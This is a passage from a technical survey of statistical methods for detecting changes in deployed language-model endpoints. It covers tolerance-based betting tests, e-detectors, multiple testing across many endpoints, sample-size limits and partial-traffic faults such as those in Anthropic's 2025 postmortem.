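D²/2 ≤ G ≤ ln(1 + D).

The upper limit holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, a step that Pandeva and colleagues use in their own proof. For the lower limit, scale the best network down by the factor D. The logarithm is concave and φ(b) − φ(b′) lies between −1 and 1, so the growth is at least

(1 + D)/2 · ln(1 + D) + (1 − D)/2 · ln(1 − D),

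which is at least D²/2. In the example the limits are 0.001 and 0.049, and G is 0.010.

The error comes from Proposition 2 of the paper, which states that D exceeds ε exactly when the best growth after the fee is positive. The proof takes a result of Pandeva and colleagues for zero tolerance, that the distance is positive exactly when the best growth is positive, and then subtracts ε from the growth. But two quantities that are always positive together need not exceed ε together. Only one direction of the proposition holds, namely that D exceeds ε if the growth after the fee is positive.

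Proposition 1 is formally correct but weaker than it seems. It guarantees detection if, for every pair of models with D above ε, the training procedure finds a network that is profitable after the fee. No procedure can do this, because when D is only just above ε, ln(1 + D) is below ε and every network loses. The proof still works for any single change whose growth exceeds the fee, provided that training finds a good enough network. A distance above √(2ε) is always enough for growth to exceed the fee. That threshold is 0.087 for a tolerance of 0.0038 and 0.39 for a tolerance of 0.076. This problem doesn't affect the exact test, which has no fee.

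### What the reported distances measure

The false-positive bound holds for the true distance, but the tester has only an estimate. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased, because the distance is defined using the best possible network and they estimate it with one trained on limited data. To imitate what the test can achieve in practice, they also average the results of two networks, one trained on a single batch and the other on nearly all the batches. When they gave the network more toxicity data, the estimated distances for the more heavily altered models kept rising until the data ran out.

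Another problem is that the formula takes the geometric mean of the multipliers in a batch. This mean is close to 1 when the models are similar, so the reported values are presumably the excess over 1, which is roughly the growth rate G rather than the distance D. In the example, the excess would be 0.010, a fifth of the true distance. A growth rate of 0.0038 could correspond to any distance from 0.0038 to about 0.087. If the estimated distances are in fact growth rates, that would also explain why detection in the toxicity experiment faded near them, since the test stops working when the fee reaches the growth rate.

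An estimate that is too low makes the tolerance too strict. Suppose a tester considers the change from 50% to 40% acceptable and sets ε to its growth rate, 0.0101. The true distance is 0.05, so the change the tester meant to allow lies outside the null hypothesis, and alpha no longer limits how often the test raises an alarm. For a bettor who knows the best stake, the wealth has no tendency to grow or shrink, but random swings take it to 20 in nearly three quarters of runs of 4,000 pairs. The three unexpected alarms in the toxicity experiment may have been correct rejections of this kind.

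One remedy is to derive ε from the total variation and skip the estimate. A tester willing to ignore any change that affects at most 2% of scores can set ε to 2q × 0.02. The null hypothesis then includes all such changes, whatever the network learns, but the test loses some power.

Another remedy is to test the tolerance on changes that should not matter. Rauba and colleagues do something similar for medical prompts. In their procedure, the user lists control changes, which should not affect the recommendation, and target changes, which should, and the procedure counts how often the test flags each kind. A tester could run the tolerance test on many fresh samples from a harmless variant, such as the baseline with different sampling settings, and raise ε until alarms are rare. The tester should then confirm the chosen ε in further runs with new answers, since the first runs were used to choose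 it. This takes as many runs as same-model comparisons do, and the result applies only to the variants tested and to runs of that length.

### A fee in proportion to the stake

The blind spot comes from charging the same fee for a cautious bet as for a bold one. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid this in a test of whether an automated system treats two groups of people differently. Applied to two models, their multiplier is

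1 + λ(b − b′ − m),

where λ is the stake and m is the largest acceptable difference between the average scores. The fee is now λm, so a smaller stake pays a smaller fee. If the true difference is at most m, the multiplier averages at most 1. If the difference is larger, a small enough stake always makes the wealth grow.

When scores are 0 or 1 and q = 0.25, a neural net distance of ε equals a difference of 2ε between the two rates, so we can compare the two fees directly. The table uses the example of 50% against 40%, the best stake for each test, and the hypothesis that the baseline's rate is higher by at most the tolerance.

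| Tolerance ε | Allowed difference in rates | Pairs needed, fixed fee | Pairs needed, proportional fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 298 | 298 |
| 0.005 | 1 point | 591 | 367 |
| 0.02 | 4 points | wealth shrinks | 822 |
| 0.03 | 6 points | wealth shrinks | 1,845 |

To allow for changes in either direction, Chugg and colleagues split the starting money between two games, one for each direction, and reject when either reaches 2/alpha in units of its own starting stake. They prove that the test eventually rejects any difference Δ above m, after an expected number of pairs of order

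1/(Δ − m)² · ln(1/(α(Δ − m)²)).

The cost therefore depends on how far the change goes beyond the tolerance. Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

The paper's range of stakes needs a correction because it includes negative values, and a negative λ would make money when nothing has changed. With identical models, m = 0.06 and λ = −0.1, the multiplier averages 1.006, so a learning bettor would eventually reject an unchanged model. The tester must keep λ at zero or above in both games. The paper's experiments used the version without a tolerance, so they don't show how well the version with one works in practice.

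The same idea fixes the neural-network test. The multiplier 1 + λ(φ(b) − φ(b′) − ε), with λ between 0 and 1/(2q + ε), is never negative, and it averages at most 1 whenever D is at most ε, by steps 1 and 2 of the proof above. If D is larger than ε and training finds a network whose average gap also exceeds ε, some positive stake makes the wealth grow. The tester should train the network to widen the average gap and choose the stake separately, because the original training goal may produce a cautious bet whose gap is smaller than ε.

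### A tolerance on the average score

A tester who cares only about an average can do without networks and bets. Podkopaev and Ramdas compare an upper limit for the baseline with a lower limit for the model now in use:

1. Compute a 97.5% upper confidence limit U for the baseline's average score from a stored sample.
2. After each new answer from the current model, compute a lower limit L for its average, using a method that keeps L below the true average at all times with a probability of at least 97.5%. Such a running series of limits is called a confidence sequence.
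3. Raise an alarm as soon as L is greater than U + ε.

If the true increase is at most ε, an alarm requires U to be too low or L to be too high at some point. Each error has at most a 2.5% chance of happening, so the false-positive rate is at most 5% however long the tester keeps looking. The method needs only scores with a fixed range, which behaviour scores have. It also works for a model whose behaviour keeps drifting, if the hypothesis is about its average behaviour since monitoring began.

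A regulator can reuse the stored baseline answers indefinitely, which the betting tests don't allow, but the effective tolerance is wider. If 200 of 2,000 stored answers were toxic, U is about 11.3%. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm sounds only when L exceeds 13.3%, so the test may never detect a rise from 10% to 13%. Only a larger baseline sample can fix this.

Later work on deployed models tests the same kind of hypothesis. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the running average loss has ever exceeded its normal level by more than a tolerance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) looks for increases in a model's average loss and, on average, detects larger increases sooner.

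For a sample of fixed size, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) sets the threshold so that a difference exactly equal to the tolerance, ε, causes a false alarm with probability alpha, approximately, in large samples. Smaller differences are less likely to cause a false alarm, so the false-positive rate stays at or below alpha for every acceptable difference. For example, suppose 10% of 10,000 baseline answers are toxic, compared with 13% of 10,000 answers from the modified model, and the tolerance is 2 points. In the ordinary calculation for two models, the rise of 3 points is 2.2 standard errors above the tolerance, and the one-sided p-value is 0.013. The paper's own test compares one group's average with a reference value, and it assumes that the error in the reference value is much smaller than the sampling error in the average. A baseline sample of the same size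 as the new one would not meet this condition.

Tang and colleagues distinguish between certifying a violation and screening for one. For screening, they offer tests that reject more often than alpha when the difference equals the tolerance, in order to miss fewer changes just beyond it. A developer who only wants an early warning might accept the extra false positives, but a regulator shouldn't rely on such a test to accuse a provider.

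### A tolerance for each behaviour

A developer may accept a slight rise in refusals but no rise in toxicity. The neural-network test can use several scores for each answer, but it has only one tolerance, which applies to their joint distribution. The joint distance is at least as large as the distance for any single behaviour if the set of networks includes those that ignore the other scores. So with a joint tolerance of 0.02, the test can correctly raise an alarm even when every single behaviour has moved by less than 0.02.

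Richter and colleagues suggest running a separate test for each behaviour, each with its own tolerance, and dividing alpha among the tests as in the exact test. The tests can use any valid method of accounting for the tolerance. Averaging the wealths works here too, because each wealth process is valid for its own tolerance.

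## Repeating the test for months and across many models

False alarms accumulate when a test is repeated. If a regulator checks an endpoint hourly with alpha at 0.05, the 8,760 checks in a year can cause about 438 false alarms even if the endpoint never changes. For the 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, the total would be about 83,000. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that even a daily check that rejects when p is below 0.05 will almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. If the checks are independent, the chance of a year without one is less than one in a hundred million.

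### Dividing alpha by the number of checks

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. For hourly checks over a year with an alpha of 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057, to be significant.

Some tests can't produce a p-value that small. With ten replies from each version, the log-probability test has 184,756 possible splits, and the real split always ties with its mirror image, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/184,756, or 0.000011. This is nearly twice the limit, so the corrected test could never reject, even if the provider had installed a completely different model. With 11 replies from each version, the smallest p-value falls to 0.0000028, which is enough for one endpoint. Monitoring all 189 endpoints for a year takes 15 replies from each version. A tester who uses random shuffles instead of counting every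 split needs at least 175,199 shuffles per test.

Even with enough replies, the correction wastes evidence. If an update produced a p-value of 0.01 every hour for a month, with fresh answers from both versions at each check, the combined evidence would be overwhelming, but no single check would reject. The tester also has to choose an end date in advance.

### Two kinds of guarantee

The betting test can run indefinitely with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. But it is a poor monitor because it tends to lose money while the model is unchanged, and it must win that money back before it can detect a later change.

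In the earlier example, a score is 1 for 50% of the baseline's outputs. If the tester collects ten pairs of answers an hour with a stake of 0.2, the wealth shrinks by about 1% per pair while the modified model also scores 50%, and is around 10⁻³⁸⁸ after a year. If the modified model's rate then falls to 40%, the wealth grows by about 1% per pair and needs another year to reach 20. A tester who learns the stake loses less, but may have to relearn it after the model changes. Farran shows for one kind of learned bet that a longer unchanged history can delay when the bets start to increase the wealth.

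Standing monitors therefore usually have a different guarantee, which allows false alarms but limits how often they occur. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define the average run length as the expected time until the first alarm when nothing has changed. A monitor with an average run length of 8,760 hours raises a false alarm about once a year if the tester restarts it after each one. Allowing false alarms lets the monitor react as quickly to a change in its third year as to one in its first week.

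### Starting a new game every round

The tester doesn't know when a change will happen, so a good monitor starts a new betting game in every round, each with 1 unit of money. Two classical methods do this. The Shiryaev–Roberts method adds up the wealth of all the games, and CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) uses the largest wealth of any single game.

The tester doesn't have to keep track of thousands of games. If L is the multiplier in round t, the two statistics are

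- Shiryaev–Roberts: Sₜ = Lₜ · (Sₜ₋₁ + 1)
- CUSUM: Cₜ = Lₜ · max(Cₜ₋₁, 1)

and both start at zero. In the first formula, the added 1 is the money for the new game. In the second, the maximum drops any old game that has less money than a new one would. Here are six rounds with a stake of 0.2, compared with a single game that started in round 1.

| Round | Multiplier | Single game | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
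|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.20 | 4.13 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.44 | 6.15 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 1.11 | 1.73 | 8.58 |

After two bad rounds, the single game takes three wins to recover its starting money. By round 4, those losses no longer affect CUSUM. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic rises by 1 per round on average even if nothing changes, because the tester adds money every round, so the threshold has to account for this rise.

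Shin and colleagues call a non-negative statistic M an e-detector if, when nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time τ is at most the expected value of τ:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

Shiryaev–Roberts meets this condition because the tester has bet τ units by time τ, and fair games return no more than that on average. CUSUM also meets it because it uses the largest balance in any single game, which is never more than the total across all games.

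To bound false alarms, let N be the time when M first reaches 1/α. Then 1/α ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N], so the average run length is at least 1/α. (If there is some chance that the alarm never sounds, the average run length is infinite and the bound still holds.) The proof requires only that the multipliers average at most 1 given everything seen so far, so it also covers the neural-network bets and the multipliers with a tolerance from the earlier sections. An average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the tester can still split the money between several stakes.

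A threshold of 20 now guarantees an average of at least 20 rounds before a false alarm, rather than a 5% error probability. That is useless for a monitor that runs every hour. To average at least a year between false alarms, the hourly monitor needs a threshold of 8,760. If it collects ten pairs an hour, it can multiply the ten multipliers together and treat the hour as one round.

When the distributions before and after the change are known exactly, CUSUM with an exactly calibrated threshold has the shortest worst-case delay of any method with the same average run length. Testers seldom know enough to calibrate the threshold exactly. Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts in that case, because it never raises the alarm later than CUSUM when both use the threshold 1/α.

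### How soon a false alarm may come

*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) notes that a bound on the average run length alone allows false alarms to come early. For example, a monitor that raises a false alarm within its first hour half the time, and after two years the other half, has an average run length of about one year.

E-detectors prevent this behaviour. If a tester stops at the alarm or after T rounds, whichever comes first, the defining condition of an e-detector implies that the expected value of M at that point is at most T. Since M is at least 1/α whenever the alarm has sounded, the probability of a false alarm within T rounds is at most αT. With a threshold of 8,760, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 8.3%.

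A regulator can use the same formula to limit the chance of a false alarm over a fixed period. To keep it at or below 5% over a year of hourly checks, the threshold is 8,760/0.05 = 175,200. This is the Bonferroni factor again, but the evidence now accumulates from hour to hour.

A test can also keep starting new games and still bound the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Farran gives the game that starts in round t only 1/(t(t + 1)) units of money. These amounts add up to 1 over all time, so Ville's inequality applies to the games' combined money, and a threshold of 20 again limits the probability to 5%. The recursion becomes Mₜ = Lₜ · (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ is the new game's starting money. The drawback is that late games start with very little money. A game that starts after a year of hourly rounds must multiply its money about 1.5 billion times to reach 20 on its own.

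The next table compares these guarantees when the modified model's rate falls from 50% to 40% near the end of the first year. For a single game, the number of pairs is the logarithm of the growth needed, divided by the growth rate. In the first three rows, that game starts when the modified model's rate falls, and the other games can only make the alarm come earlier.

| Guarantee if nothing changes | Growth needed | Pairs needed after the change |
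|---|---|---|
| One false alarm a year on average | 8,760-fold | 900 |
| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year | 175,200-fold | 1,200 |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, with new games | 1.5 billion-fold | 2,100 |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, with one game from the start | about 10³⁸⁹-fold | 89,000 |

At ten pairs an hour, the first three take about four, five and nine days. Since wealth grows exponentially, a much stricter guarantee delays a regulator's alarm by only a few days, which is probably worth accepting when an alarm amounts to an accusation. A developer who can check an alarm in an afternoon may prefer the faster monitor.

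### When only stored outputs remain

All these calculations assume that each new answer is paired with a baseline answer that has not been used before. A regulator that stored 2,000 baseline answers and tested ten pairs an hour would run out after 200 hours.

Zhou and colleagues reuse a small stored sample indefinitely. They call it the calibration set. In each round, the tester chooses a function f that should give higher values after a change than before it, observes one new output X, and multiplies by

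1 + λ · (f(X) − the average of f over the calibration set).

The multipliers feed a Shiryaev–Roberts recursion with threshold 1/α. The stored average only estimates the old model's average of f, because it comes from m stored outputs. If it were exact, the multiplier would average 1 while the model was unchanged, and the usual proof would apply. Instead, the theorem guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α only in the limit as m grows, not for any particular m.

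The theorem has conditions that a tester can break by accident. The stored outputs must be a random sample from the old model's distribution, and the tester must never use them to choose f. The functions must come from a family simple enough that the stored averages approach the true averages for every function at once. The new outputs must be independent draws from one distribution until the change. Xie points out that real conversations seldom satisfy this last condition, because users choose their next prompts in response to earlier answers. A tester can avoid this problem by sending prompts drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

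Zhou and colleagues simulated unchanged streams with 10, 30, 100 and 1,000 stored items. The average run length exceeded its target in every setting except the one with 10 items and the longest target, 10,000 rounds. They therefore used 30 items in their experiments.

That result is reassuring for short runs, but it's an average over many calibration sets, and a regulator has only one. Suppose f marks toxic answers, the true rate is 10%, and λ is 0.5. There is a 41% chance that two or fewer of the 30 stored answers are toxic, in which case the wealth tends to grow even though nothing has changed. With one toxic answer in 30, a monitor with a threshold of 8,760 would typically raise a false alarm within about 370 answers. Calibration sets with too many toxic answers give very long runs, which keep the average high, and in the simulations with a fixed f the average run length was far above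 its target. With 2,000 stored answers, the chance of the wealth drifting upward like this is below 1%.

The problem should be milder when f keeps changing, because the error in the stored average then changes too. At a target of 300 rounds, Zhou and colleagues also compared the whole distribution of false-alarm times with that of a monitor that used the true average. With 30 stored items, the two distributions were similar for both fixed and learned functions. A monitor that tests hourly or more often for a year needs more stored items than the 30 this check supports.

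They then tested how quickly the method detects real changes, on three kinds of data:

- restaurant reviews, where the share mentioning the ambience rose from 52% to 88%;
- bird photographs, where the share with a yellow bill rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with a white crown from 30% to 95%;
- notes from a rheumatology department at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI system drafts the record of a visit and the doctor edits it. The vendor had updated the model on a known date, and the data covered 60 days on either side.

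Some monitors learned f from embeddings. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere, and bet on the answers. On the reviews, the question-based monitor was the fastest of those that learned f. On the medical notes, the embeddings did better, probably because the update had changed the drafts' whole structure. Every monitor that learned f was also substantially faster on the notes than those that watched a direction fixed in advance. An average of the two e-detectors came first or second among the learning monitors on every dataset.

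The questions also gave the hospital information it could act on. Across the learned questions about unneeded content in the drafts, the share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60% after the update, and many of the rheumatologists had reported less unnecessary information. But the language model that answers the questions could itself cause false alarms, because if its provider updates it during monitoring, the scores change even though the monitored system has not.

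### Monitoring commercial services

Published monitors of live services mostly rely on rules of thumb. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, collected more than 1.7 million one-token replies from 189 endpoints at ten providers over more than four months. Their rule compares neighbouring 24-hour windows and requires both a jump of at least 12 standard deviations and an average difference in log probability of at least 1.0.

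The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven providers. Fireworks had nine in 4.1 endpoint-years of observation, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. Thirty-four of the 37 involved models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, so no provider has confirmed any of them.

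Without some knowledge of the distribution, a threshold of twelve standard deviations doesn't ensure a low false-positive rate, because a quantity can be that far above its mean with a probability of up to 1/145. Over a year of hourly checks, that could mean 60 false alarms per endpoint. The real rate is probably much lower, partly because of the absolute floor of 1.0. A difference that large means the typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7.

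The floor also removes most of the method's sensitivity. In the laboratory, the same statistic could detect a single step of fine-tuning, but the live rule ignores all but large shifts, so 37 may undercount the real changes. Comparing neighbouring windows can miss slow drift, because each window looks almost the same as the one before, even when the model has changed a lot over several months. A regulator should therefore keep comparing a model's outputs with those of the certified version.

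Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues sampled 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days using border inputs, the prompts on which two tokens tie. They applied the rule described earlier, with a threshold of 0.5 and at least four days on either side.

Eight endpoints met the rule. The change at one matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which on 29 January had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model with twice as many parameters. Two others served a DeepSeek model, on Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Their changes may be related to a similar redirection that Together announced on 23 January, but neither host has confirmed this. The changes at the other five have no known cause.

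The four-day requirement protects well against noise that is independent from day to day, but not against noise that lasts for days, such as when a provider sends requests to different machines for a week. It also misses any change in the first or last four days of the 23, and any change that the provider quickly reverses. This rule has no proved bound on false positives either.

A third system, Stability Monitor, comes closer to the methods in this section (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*). It sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint every few hours, 800 requests in all. It converts the answers to embeddings and compares them with a stored baseline in a permutation test, then turns the p-values into e-values and accumulates them. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and uses the newest answers as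 the next baseline.

In controlled trials, the system detected a change of model family, version, serving software or numerical precision at the next check. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025, it also flagged a change in a live service run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

The paper doesn't prove a bound on false alarms, and two details of the method make such a bound doubtful. First, every p-value compares new answers with the same baseline. If that baseline is unusual by chance, the later p-values all tend to be small, and multiplying the e-values would count the same chance deviation many times. Second, the system calculates each p-value as the fraction of shuffles that give a result at least as extreme as the observed one, which can be zero. A common formula for converting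 a p-value to an e-value, 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of zero into infinite evidence.

Its results on one Kimi model show how much the test depends on the baseline. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model on the host DeepInfra flagged a change, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, never did. A host that spreads requests over different machines may produce this pattern without updating the model. A baseline collected over several days would include more of this ordinary variation.

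### Many endpoints at once

A tester who watches 189 endpoints and finds 12 with small p-values wants to know how many of the 12 have really changed. The strictest approach is the Bonferroni correction. For a single round of tests at 5%, it flags only endpoints with p-values of at most 0.05/189, or about 0.00026, which keeps the chance of flagging any unchanged endpoint at or below 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged endpoints that have not changed. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most αr/K, and flags the first r endpoints. With 189 endpoints, the limit for r = 12 is 0.0032, so if 12 p-values are at most 0.003, the procedure flags all 12, even if none of them is below the Bonferroni limit. The guarantee requires independent tests or certain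 kinds of positive dependence.

Repeating this test every hour brings back the original problem. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that the problem is unavoidable for any monitor with a finite average run length. Even if nothing ever changes, such a monitor eventually raises an alarm. Every discovery reported at that moment is false, so the false discovery rate is 100%, however long the alarm took.

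Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the expected monitoring time. Each of the K endpoints gets its own e-detector, and the tester chooses between two rules:

- The Bonferroni version flags every endpoint whose detector reaches K/α. The expected number of false flags in the report is then at most α times the expected monitoring time.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg version finds the largest r for which r detectors are at least K/(αr), and flags those r. The false discovery rate is then at most α times the expected monitoring time.

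To keep the error at 5% over a known period, the tester sets α to 0.05 divided by the number of rounds. Dandapanthula and Ramdas do this for 100 simulated streams over 400 rounds. If only one stream changes, its statistic must reach 800,000, but if five change together, each needs to reach only 160,000. In these simulations, the Benjamini–Hochberg version found more real changes, and sooner, than an older CUSUM method adjusted for the same period.

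For 189 endpoints and a year of hourly rounds, the test statistic for a single endpoint has to reach about 33 million. In the example of 50% against 40%, this takes about 520 more pairs than monitoring one endpoint with the same 5% limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg version suits a developer choosing which models to re-evaluate, since the developer can tolerate one needless evaluation in 20. A regulator that will publicly name providers needs the Bonferroni version, because a false accusation harms the provider that receives it even if such accusations are a small share on average.

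Neither version requires the endpoints to be independent, which matters because many of them share hardware, software or a provider. But each multiplier must still average at most 1 given what the tester has seen on all the endpoints, not just on that multiplier's endpoint.

If the tester only needs to know whether anything has changed, they can average the detectors and use the ordinary threshold 1/α, as in the betting test for several behaviours. In the running example, with ten behaviours and a threshold of 8,760, a change in only one behaviour takes roughly 230 more pairs to detect, while a change that moves all ten together takes no more pairs than usual.

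## How many samples are needed, and which changes are missed

A limit on the false-positive rate holds for any number of answers. The chance of detecting a real change depends on how many answers the tester collects, how large the change is, and how many prompts or requests it affects.

### Detecting a change eventually, or by a given time

The exact betting test of Richter and colleagues eventually detects any change if its network learns well enough. This means that, in the long run, the expected growth of the log wealth in round t must stay above a constant times √(ln t / t). This threshold falls towards zero, so even a network that learns slowly can meet the condition. But the tester can't check the condition in advance, and it doesn't limit how many samples detection may take. The guarantee applies even to the earlier example of toxicity rising from 10% to 10.1%, which takes about a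 million pairs to detect with the best stake.

Power is more useful for planning because it is calculated for a given number of answers. But the tester has to specify the change first, because power depends on its size. With 100 answers, a test detects a rise from 10% to 40% almost every time, but a rise from 10% to 18% less than a third of the time.

Any test that keeps its false-positive rate at α and is certain to eventually detect a given change needs, on average, at least ln(1/α)/K observations. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence, on a logarithmic scale, that one observation gives against the unchanged model that best imitates the change. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) derives minimums of this type and shows that suitable tests attain them in several settings. In the example of 50% against 40%, K is 0.0101 and the minimum is 298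 pairs, which is what the betting test needs with its best stake. No other bet on the same scores can lower this average, so a tester who wants to use fewer pairs needs more informative scores or prompts.

For samples of fixed size, the earlier result of Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues on small changes in the weights gives a similar minimum for a single prompt. Let u be the size of the change times the prompt's signal-to-noise ratio. With n answers, the best possible test misses the change with a probability of about

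Pr(Z ≤ z − u√n),

where Z is a standard normal variable and z is 1.645 for alpha = 0.05. To reach 80% power, the tester needs about 6.2/u² answers. The best test knows exactly which change to look for, so a real tester needs more.

### Why the worst case is hopeless for text

Suppose each model picks one of n possible answers, and the tester knows nothing else about either distribution. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many answers it takes to tell two identical distributions from two that are at least d apart. Here d is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or twice the total variation distance. To be right at least two thirds of the time, the tester needs a number of answers from each model of order

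max{ n^(2/3) / d^(4/3), n^(1/2) / d² }.

They give a test that achieves this and prove that no test can do better, apart from a constant factor.

The n^(1/2) term comes from an easier problem, in which the tester already knows that the baseline picks evenly among all n answers. The tester can then look for repeated answers, which are more common when the distribution is uneven. Repeats start to appear at around √n samples, which is why a group of 23 people is likely to include two with the same birthday.

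The n^(2/3) term arises because chance variation in matches among common answers can obscure a change in the rare ones. Suppose both models spend half their probability on the same n^(2/3) common answers. Each model spends the other half on n/4 rare answers, which are the same for both models if nothing has changed and entirely different if something has. The tester collects k answers from each model and counts the pairs that match across the two samples. Rare answers produce about k²/n matches if the model is unchanged and none if it has changed. But the number of matches from common answers varies by chance by about k/(2n^(1/3)), which is smaller than the k²/n difference only when k is above roughly n^(2/3)/2. With fewer samples, most common answers turn up once at most, so the tester can't identify and exclude them. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) presents this kind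 of construction and credits Paul Valiant with the proof that no algorithm using far fewer than n^(2/3) samples can tell the two cases apart.

The next table shows the formula's values, without its constant factor, for a change that moves a tenth of the probability to other answers (d = 0.2).

| What the tester compares | n | n^(2/3) / d^(4/3) | n^(1/2) / d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score rounded to ten levels | 10 | 40 | 79 |
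| The first token, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10⁵ | 18,000 | 7,900 |
| A whole answer of 50 tokens | 10²⁵⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶⁷ | 3 × 10¹²⁶ |

The larger number in each row applies. A test of whole answers that can detect every possible change would need more samples than there are atoms in the universe, and knowing the baseline distribution exactly doesn't make it practical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) describes a test that compares text samples with a fully known distribution, and the number of samples it needs still grows exponentially with string length.

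Reducing the error probability takes comparatively few extra samples. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives the sample size for any error probability δ. The first term of the formula grows with the cube root of log(1/δ), so cutting the error from one in three to one in a thousand less than doubles that term. Allowing a tolerance takes many more samples. Chan and colleagues note that telling a larger distance from a small one, rather than from zero, takes on the order of n/log n samples instead of n^(2/3).

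### Why coarser statistics still work

These limits apply when a test must detect every change of a given size. Tests of language models work because they measure a few features that ordinary updates tend to change.

Chan and colleagues also studied a different distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability. To detect a distance d₂, the tester needs about √b/d₂² samples, where b is an upper limit on the sum of squared probabilities in each distribution. The formula no longer includes n, the number of possible answers. Gao and colleagues' exact-match kernel measures the square of this distance.

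This distance can be tiny even when the two models never give the same answer. If each model spreads its output evenly over its own N answers, d₂² is 2/N and b is 1/N, so the tester needs about √N/2 answers. That is fine for a choice among six tools but impractical for paragraphs, where N is enormous. The Hamming kernel avoids this problem by counting tokens at each position, and a toxicity score avoids it by sorting all texts into a few levels, so many different answers contribute to the same count. However, a change that doesn't affect those counts goes undetected with any number of samples.

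### A shift in an average

For two samples of n scores with standard deviation σ, the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at alpha = 0.05 reaches 80% power when the true difference g is about 2.8 standard errors, so

n ≈ 15.7 σ² / g².

Halving the difference quadruples the number of answers.

| Change in the share of toxic answers | Answers needed from each model |
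|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 200 |
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 10% to 11% | 15,000 |
| 10% to 10.1% | 1.4 million |

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proves that the 1/g² rule is unavoidable when the averages are well away from 0 and 1, even if the verifier can question a better-informed party that it doesn't trust.

Far fewer answers are needed to detect a behaviour that the baseline never shows. The tester can reject as soon as the behaviour appears once, and ln(1/δ)/g answers keep the probability of missing it to at most δ. At δ = 0.05, detecting a rise from 0% to 1% takes 300 answers, compared with 15,000 for a rise from 10% to 11%. But knowing that the baseline's rate is zero is difficult. If the behaviour is absent from 2,000 stored baseline answers, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below 0.15%.

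### A change that reaches only some requests

Changes to a live service often affect only part of its traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that degraded the company's Claude models in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could read longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

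If a share s of the requests goes to a different model R, the tester samples from the mixture

Q = (1 − s)P + sR.

If a fault affects a share s of requests, every average moves by s times as much as it would in a complete swap, so the tester needs 1/s² times as many answers. At 16%, that is about 39 times as many. The same holds for the maximum mean discrepancy, because its squared value is multiplied by s² while its random noise stays the same. The table assumes a test that could detect the fault with 250 answers per model if it affected every request.

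| Where the fault occurred | Share of Sonnet 4 requests | Answers needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service, worst hour | 16% | 9,800 |
| Anthropic's own service, from 5 August | 0.8% | 3.9 million |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 77 million |
| Google Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 15 trillion |

Cai and colleagues found the same loss of power when they ran the MMD test on large Llama models and mixed in answers from a copy compressed to 8 bits. With the copy supplying 20% of the answers, the test's rejection rate was about alpha, no better than chance. By the 1/s² rule, the test would have needed 25 times as many answers to match the power it has with the copy supplying all of them.

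Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had reached a wrong server, follow-ups in the same conversation tended to go there too. A tester who asked 1,000 questions in one conversation during the worst hour could have had about an 84% chance of never reaching a wrong server. Twenty separate conversations would have had a 97% chance of reaching one at least once. The stickiness may also explain why some users had serious trouble while others noticed nothing.

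Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. The company says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, which missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It now intends to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

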